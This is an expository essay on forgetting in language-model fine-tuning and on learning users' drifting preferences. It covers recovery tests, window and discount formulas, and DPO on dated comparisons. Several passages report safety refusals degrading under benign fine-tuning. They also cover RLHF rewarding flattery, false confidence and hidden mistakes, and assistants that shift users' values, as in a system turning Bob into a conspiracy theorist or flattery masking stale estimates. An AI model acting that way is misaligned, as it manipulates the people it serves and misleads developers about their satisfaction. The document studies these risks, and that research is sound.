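Fine-tuning can damage safety training even when the examples do little to push the weights directly against it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by choosing harmless examples with as little such conflict as possible. This reduced the damage, but the models still lost much of their tendency to refuse, because general drift during ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cause the loss. Similarly, Bhandari and colleagues' models forgot earlier goals even though the weight changes for the two goals were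 almost perpendicular.

Training on the model's own answers doesn't prevent the loss when the new reward favours something else. Sabbaghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models more helpful on complex tasks, and the models began to write longer, more detailed answers, including to harmful requests. Safety fell in every model, although less in those with a smaller λ.

Fine-tuning may stop a model from refusing harmful requests without erasing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, a linear classifier can still use the model's internal activity to distinguish the two.

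This doesn't show that the model retained what it learned from human feedback. It could have learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during training on ordinary text, before it received any feedback. The feedback taught it how to respond to them, and it no longer responds that way. Testing whether any effect of the feedback remains would require comparing the model with a copy that never had safety training.

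### Lessons that a reminder brings back

After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, the larger Llama model in Chen and colleagues' study also failed at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model may have started treating every request as a puzzle, since 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it had learned about conversation.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) studies cases in which a model performs badly on an old task but still has the knowledge for it. In a controlled experiment, accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then tried to recover the old task by retraining, reasoning that the model would score close to 100% afterward if it still had the knowledge needed for the test, and close to zero if it didn't.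 They concluded that the drop didn't reflect a real loss of knowledge.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that retraining on only 50 to 100 examples is often enough to reverse spurious forgetting, whereas real forgetting requires extensive retraining on the full data. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored lost abilities without any retraining.

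A recovery test is most convincing when the reminder couldn't have taught the answers. Suppose an assistant learned 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no preferences in March and does no better than chance on them after June. The developer retrains it on 50 of them, and it then gets 900 of the other 950 right, compared with about 475 by guessing. Since the 50 answers contain no information about the others, the assistant must have kept most of what it learned in March.

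Real preferences are usually related, so an assistant retrained on 50 choices of careful drafts may come to prefer careful drafts everywhere by generalising from those 50, not because it retained the March feedback. To tell these apart, the developer needs to retrain a second model that had the same earlier training except for the March feedback. If the first model needs 50 examples to reach a given accuracy and the second needs 500, the March feedback reduced the number of examples needed by 90%. Psychologists call this difference "savings".

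*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. The experimenters retrained their models on the first language, tested them every 100 steps and estimated how many steps each needed to reach a set accuracy. They then swapped groups of layers between a model that had once known the language and a comparison model, and measured relearning again to find out where in the network the advantage lay.

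If a fine-tuned model relearns a preference faster than a suitable comparison model learns it, that is good evidence that something useful survived, but it doesn't show what. For example, earlier feedback may have taught an assistant to notice how carefully a draft was written. That skill would help it relearn a preference for careful drafts, but it might help just as much with a preference for careless ones. A developer could check by retraining one copy on the original judgements and another on the opposite ones. If both copies learn equally fast, the model probably retained the distinction between careful and careless drafts, but not which kind the user preferred.

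Slow relearning is also hard to interpret. The information may be gone, or later training may have left the weights in a state from which gradient descent progresses slowly. In the second case, a different prompt or a longer reminder might still reveal the information.

Even when a reminder can restore a hidden preference, a developer who has deleted all the March feedback must first notice that something is missing and then ask the user for new examples. Until then, the assistant behaves as if the preference had been erased.

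### Forgetting as inconsistent prediction

All these tests require knowing which old abilities to check. Sanati and colleagues, who proved that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget, define forgetting in a way that doesn't require this. A learner's current state implies predictions about what it will observe. Suppose it samples observations from those predictions and trains on them as if they were real. It has learned nothing about the world, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the update has lost something the learner knew.

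Let q be the learner's predictions now, and let q*ₖ be its average predictions after k updates on its own made-up observations. The learner's propensity to forget is

Γₖ = D(q ‖ q*ₖ),

where D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, such as the KL divergence.

In the drafts example, one learner keeps a count. Its prior and the user's choices add up to 6 careful drafts and 4 fast ones, so it assigns probability 0.6 to the next choice being careful. Another learner keeps a fading average with f = 0.9. Its average is also 0.6, and it treats future choices as independent.

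Each learner generates one choice, which is careful with probability 0.6. The count becomes 7 of 11 if the choice is careful and 6 of 11 if it isn't, so its average prediction is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. The fading average becomes 0.64 or 0.54, which also averages to 0.6. For a single future choice, neither learner seems to forget anything, but their predictions differ for two choices together.

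| Predicted chance that two future choices are both careful | Count | Fading average |
|---|---|---|
| Before any made-up choices | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| After 1 made-up choice | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| After 100 made-up choices | 38.2% | 51.2% |

The count starts above 36% because one careful choice would raise its predicted probability of another. The count's prediction never changes on average, so it doesn't forget. The fading average slowly replaces what it learned from the user with its own random samples. If this continues long enough, it predicts with near certainty either that the user always wants careful drafts or that they always want fast ones. Sanati and colleagues give the same explanation for why models that generate text or images get worse when they train on their own output.

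Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it uses a reward to determine which answers become more likely. The reward adds outside information that the made-up choices in this definition don't contain.

To estimate Γₖ, Sanati and colleagues copy the learner many times, let each copy train on its own predictions, and compare the copies' average predictions with the original's. In their experiments, neural networks forgot somewhat even when the data never changed, and forgetting rose sharply when a new task began. The networks that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount rather than the least.

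By this definition, a lesson that stops affecting predictions counts as forgotten even if the information remains in the network. Sanati and colleagues count it as forgetting when a classifier's output labels are swapped, although it keeps all its weights. A retraining test might show that the same classifier had lost almost nothing, because such a test measures what a developer could still recover rather than what the learner would now predict.

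A learner with no propensity to forget can still be wrong about everything. A learner that never updates its beliefs meets the definition, and so does an exact Bayesian learner with a false assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Old scores and true values

Apart from Sanati and colleagues' measure, these experiments mostly judge retention by how well a model still does on an earlier task. A high score isn't enough to show that the model has identified what someone values. In the coding example, an assistant that wrongly believes the user enjoys careful work predicts the choices from March perfectly. It can keep that score through any number of later rounds and still mispredict the user's choices when a new tool keeps the code sound by itself.

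An average score can also hide the loss of a rare but important preference. If one question on a 1,000-question test concerns a medical emergency, and an assistant forgets the emergency instruction, its score falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

A model also does not need to keep its old score. Suppose the user approved some slow drafts by mistake in March and corrected this in June. An assistant that has learned from the correction will do worse on a test built from the March approvals than one that ignored it.

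A more direct test would use a simulated user whose values the experimenters know. One assistant would receive feedback in separate rounds, with the earlier rounds deleted, and a second would keep all the feedback. Both would then face situations, such as the new tool, where hypotheses about the user's values that fit a single round make different predictions. If only the first assistant failed, the cause would be forgetting, and if both failed, it would be the feedback or the training method.

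## People whose values change

In the earlier sections, the user's values stayed the same, so a report that was true in March was still true in June. Suppose the user says in June, "I now want careful work." The assistant has to decide whether it has learned something new about the same values or whether the values have changed.

### Revision and update

The logic of belief change distinguishes revision, in which a learner receives new information about an unchanged world, from update, in which the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book on the table, she can conclude that there is no magazine. She can't conclude this if she hears that somebody has since put a book there, because the magazine may still be there too.

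Suppose the assistant knew in March that the user approved of exactly one of fast work and careful work, but not which. The user later says that they now want careful work. If they already wanted it in March, the assistant should conclude that they don't approve of fast work. If they have come to want it since then, they approved of fast work in March and may well still approve of it. The word "now" doesn't settle which is true, since people use it both when they have changed their minds and when they have only just thought to mention something.

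Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed in 1992 that a learner should attach a time to each belief. A report that someone approved of careful work in June is then compatible with a report that the same person did not approve of it in March. Without the dates, the two reports contradict each other, and the learner has to treat one as a mistake.

A user's choices can also change while their values stay the same. In the coding example, the user worked carefully less often in June only because they were about to hand the code to someone else. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that judgements people give during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. A user who approves a fast draft on Monday and regrets it on Friday, after a client finds the mistakes, may have wanted sound work all along.

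If a person's values change only finitely many times, a learner can still identify the final ones. Suppose every observation has a negation, and the person states their position on everything at least once after the last change. The outdated reports then count as a finite number of errors about the final values, all of which the person later corrects. The stream is therefore fair for those values, and lexicographic revision identifies them from a suitable starting order. Conditioning can fail because it may have deleted the final values before the person held them.

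### Values that never settle

If the user's values never stop changing, no hypothesis about their current values stays true, so the learner has nothing to identify in the limit.

One way to restore a fixed target is to let each hypothesis describe a whole pattern of change, such as "careful work before a deadline and fast work otherwise". The learner may then be able to identify the pattern. But if each change is independent of everything before it, no amount of past evidence reveals the next one.

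When a person's values change, the usual goal is a small tracking error instead of identification. If θₙ is the strength of a preference at the nth judgement and uₙ is the learner's estimate, the tracking error is the long-run average of (uₙ − θₙ)². *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fixed from moving learning targets, where a learning target is whatever the learner is trying to find out. The learner can eventually finish if the target is fixed, but has to keep taking in new information and dropping old information if it moves.

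Limited memory can make tracking the best policy even when the truth is fixed. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability. A learner with enough memory can work out that probability, but one with a single bit of memory does best to store the latest digit and predict the next one from it, so it tracks the sequence without learning the probability.

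### How far back to look

Suppose the user's chance of picking the careful draft rises by d at each judgement. Each choice, recorded as 1 or 0, equals that chance plus noise with variance v. The learner estimates the current chance by averaging the last W choices.

Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to v/W. However, the choices in the window are about W/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the present by about dW/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

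v/W + (dW/2)².

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The derivative with respect to W is −v/W² + d²W/2, which is zero when

W = (2v/d²)^(1/3).

For a choice between two drafts, v is at most 0.25. With v = 0.25 and d = 0.001, a user who picks the careful draft 40% of the time would pick it 60% of the time after 200 choices. The best window is then the cube root of 500,000, or about 79 choices.

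| Choices in the window | Squared error from noise | Squared error from lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.00003 | 16 percentage points |
| 79 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 7 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 11 percentage points |
| 400 | 0.0006 | 0.0400 | 20 percentage points |

If the values were fixed, d would be zero and the learner should use the whole record. With drift, a learner that averages every choice does worse than one that keeps only the last 79. Even the best window leaves an error of 7 points, which more storage can't reduce as long as the learner takes a simple average. The learner could remove the lag by fitting a rising line, but that works only while the drift stays steady. If the user turned back towards fast drafts, the line would slope the wrong way for a while.

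Kumar and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a learner uses a fading average to track a quantity that wanders randomly around a fixed mean. The slower the quantity wanders, the smaller the best step size and the longer old observations should count. They also prove that the best step size doesn't depend on how much information the learner can store, so in their model limited memory is no reason to discount old evidence faster.

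The window that tracks the user best is too short to show whether the user is changing. Suppose one user has a constant 50% chance of picking the careful draft, while another's chance rises from 46% to 54% over 80 choices. The first user would pick at least two more careful drafts in the last 40 choices than in the first 40 about 37% of the time, and the second would do so about 51% of the time, so the learner would often see the same pattern from both.

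Fitting a line to the choices in the window doesn't help much. The variance of its slope is about 12v/W³, which equals 6d² at the best window, so the standard error is about 2.4 times the drift, whatever v and d are. Reducing the error to half the drift requires a window 2.9 times as long, or about 229 choices instead of 79. A learner that keeps only the choices it needs for tracking therefore usually can't distinguish a slow change from noise.

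### Changed minds and unsteady answers

Real judgements show the same ambiguity. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six scenarios, each shown twice.

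On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated scenarios 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants' answers and fitted models both varied more than average. For this group, models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. In three of four tests, the less steady group's errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training.

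Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an assistant should probably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. Their choices fit both explanations. Repeating a question within a session gives a partial check, since someone who contradicts themselves as often within one session as between sessions probably hasn't changed their values. But this check doesn't show why a lasting change occurred, and Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

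### When forgetting does no harm

If a person's old values no longer apply, a learner may be able to forget them without harm. Kumar and colleagues judge a learner by its average reward over an endless future, given a limit on computation. By this standard, forgetting information matters only if that information would have improved later predictions and later observations don't supply it again.

They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, using learners that differed in what they kept. They made each task by scrambling the pixels and labels, so that learning one task helped little with the next. Every other task used the first scramble, and each of the rest used a new one.

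- One learner could store a million old examples for replay, and another only 1,000. The second quickly forgot a task that appeared only once, but the two were about equally accurate on the images they currently had to classify.
- A third learner erased its network and stored examples after every task. When each task lasted 2,000 steps, it lost accuracy because it kept having to relearn the first task. When each lasted 20,000 steps, it did nearly as well as a learner that erased nothing, because relearning took up only a small part of the time.
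- When the experimenters cut the width of the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10, the learner that erased everything did better. The other learner gradually lost its ability to learn new tasks.

An assistant can therefore forget a user's preferences about a finished project, or preferences that the user will soon state again, with little harm. It should keep an emergency instruction, because it can't rule out needing the instruction later, and relearning it after a mistake may be too late.

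Average reward also gives no weight to anything that happens only finitely many times. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could perform badly for its first 10,000 steps without changing its long-run average. Similarly, an assistant that handled routine tasks such as email well forever could mishandle every medical emergency in a user's life and still have a perfect average. A developer who uses this standard needs to add separate requirements for rare but important wishes.

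### Training on dated preferences

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) to drifting preferences. They let the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model change with time. If training takes place at time T, the learner multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from about 14 steps earlier counts half as much as the newest one, and all the weights together add up to about 20 steps' worth of data. Ordinary DPO corresponds to γ = 1.

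They tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the preferences moved gradually over 100 steps from survey answers typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO did so about 55% of the time. When preferences switched suddenly and late, and most comparisons were reversed, the difference reached 20 percentage points. With no drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.

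In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window reached about the same accuracy as discounting but needed more training steps. Discounting keeps some information from old comparisons, while a window drops them completely.

Son and colleagues simulated the preference changes in these experiments, and in one group of tests they set γ using the date of the change, which a developer usually wouldn't know. Their method also requires the full set of comparisons with their dates. A model trained on successive batches, each deleted after use, is also influenced more by recent evidence, but the developer can't directly set how quickly older evidence loses influence, because that depends on how much the batches overlap.

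Son and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the learner loses compared with the best policy for the latest preferences. For n comparisons and d features, it is proportional to

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the most that the preferences can have changed in total. The bound approaches zero only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. If the preferences keep moving by the same amount at every step, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound increases. The theorem therefore covers people whose values gradually settle, but gives no useful guarantee for people whose values never do.

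A single discount rate may also not suit every part of a person's values. With γ = 0.95, an emergency instruction from 100 steps ago has a weight of only 0.6%. The low weight needn't matter if the model fits every comparison exactly and nothing contradicts the instruction, but in ordinary training the instruction may have almost no effect.

Developers penalize changes to a model so that it doesn't forget preferences the user hasn't mentioned recently, but the same penalty can make the model keep preferences the user has abandoned. The survey *Beyond Static Models* includes such a penalty in its general formula, even though it stresses that the target of alignment itself drifts. To set the penalty separately for each topic, a developer has to know which kinds of preference change quickly, and learning that requires a long record of preferences.

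### When the assistant changes the user

The values discussed so far drifted for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on a mental state that the system's actions can alter.

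In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later exposure a reward of 100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob reports at each moment, exposing him scores higher than doing nothing from the third step onwards. The rewards alone don't show that this is wrong, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up.

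Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count.

| Values used to judge what the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The values the person has at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The values the person has at the end | Objections from earlier count for nothing |
| The values the person had at the start | The person may have good reason to outgrow them |
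| The values the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on them |
| Current values, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current values, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, as with clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the values the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

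Judging by a person's starting values can also lead a system to change those values. Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even once he no longer wants to be. Regularly updating the reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because once the system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will tell it that he wants more conspiracy theories.

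A developer who chooses how a learner forgets also chooses, perhaps unintentionally, whether a person's earlier or later values count more. Windows and discounting give more weight to later values, while penalties on change give more weight to earlier ones. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, and note that once the model is in use, it will serve people according to their past preferences.

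When a person's values change, neither the old values nor the new ones are always the right ones to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant has lost the first request, it will place the order. If it still has that request, it can remind Alice of it, even if it decides not to refuse.

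An assistant can also change the evidence about a user's values without changing the values themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that people in RLHF usually judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery, false confidence or hidden mistakes. If a user approves a fast draft because it hides its errors, the approval is weak evidence of whether they want fast work. If a learner attributes the approval to a change in the user's values, its estimate of those values will become less accurate.

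### Accurate estimates and trapped users

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when an assistant's memory pulls a user back towards their old values. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would serve the user best in their present circumstances. For a single user, the rates of change are

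dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V) and dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user adapts to new circumstances, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If E moves at a constant speed s, the distance between the assistant's estimate and the user's values settles at s/λ, and the distance between the user's values and E settles at s(α + λ)/(λw).

The next table uses their default settings of λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and s = 0.002.

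| Assistant's pull, α | Error in its estimate of the user | User's distance from E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The assistant's tracking error is the same in every row, so a developer who measured only that error could not tell an assistant that does not influence the user from one that makes them six times as slow to adapt. The assistant stays accurate because the user slows down with it.

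Faster forgetting weakens the effect. With α = 0.1, the user's distance from E falls from 0.08 to 0.044 when λ rises from 0.1 to 1. But this version of the model leaves out noise. With real judgements, a faster update would also make the estimate less reliable, for the same reason that a short window does.

The user may not notice that the estimate is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less as its estimate gets further from their values, and that flattery hides this difference from them. With their default settings, a distance of 0.5 between the estimate and the user's values would reduce the probability of use to 29%. If flattery hid 90% of the effect, the probability would be 88%, and a developer might conclude from the continued use that the user was satisfied.

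The model depends heavily on E and treats people as better off when they adapt to their circumstances, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. If circumstances were pushing people towards cruelty, an assistant that kept them close to their old values might be doing them good. The equations show how strongly an assistant can keep people close to their old values, but not whether doing so is harmful.

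### What a deleted record hides

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person's values if it changes how likely those values are to develop in different ways, compared with a world in which the system does nothing. Detecting influence therefore requires knowing what the person's values were before, and having some idea of how they would have developed anyway.

A learner that keeps only its current estimate of a user's values has no record of what the user valued before. Suppose one user has always preferred fast drafts, and another preferred careful ones until the assistant talked them out of it. If each user has a separate learner that stores only "prefers fast drafts", the two learners' states are identical, and examining them can't show which user the assistant influenced.

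Even a running count, which keeps all the relevant evidence when a preference is fixed, can hide a change in preference. Suppose a user picked the careful draft in 120 of 200 choices before getting the assistant and in 90 of 200 choices three months later. Separate counts for the two periods show a fall from 60% to 45%, which is about three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. But the combined count is 210 of 400, the same as for a user who picked the careful draft 105 times in each period.

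The dated counts still don't show what caused the change. The user may have taken a job with tighter deadlines, for example. A developer could compare many users who have the assistant with similar users who don't, preferably after assigning it at random. If careful choices fell by 15 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second, the assistant probably caused most of the fall in the first group. This comparison estimates the average effect, and any particular user may have changed for other reasons.

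Deleting the record also makes several of the eight answers impossible to apply. Nobody can judge an outcome by the person's starting values, or check that an earlier self would have preferred it to inaction, without knowing what the person valued at the time. The present user can't always supply that information, since someone whose views have gradually shifted may not remember what they used to want.

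The record can be small. For a preference between two kinds of draft, two numbers per period are enough, as long as the first period comes before the assistant has had much chance to influence the user. The developer can store these numbers separately from the estimate that guides the assistant's behaviour, so that they can be used to check for influence without pulling the user back towards their old values.
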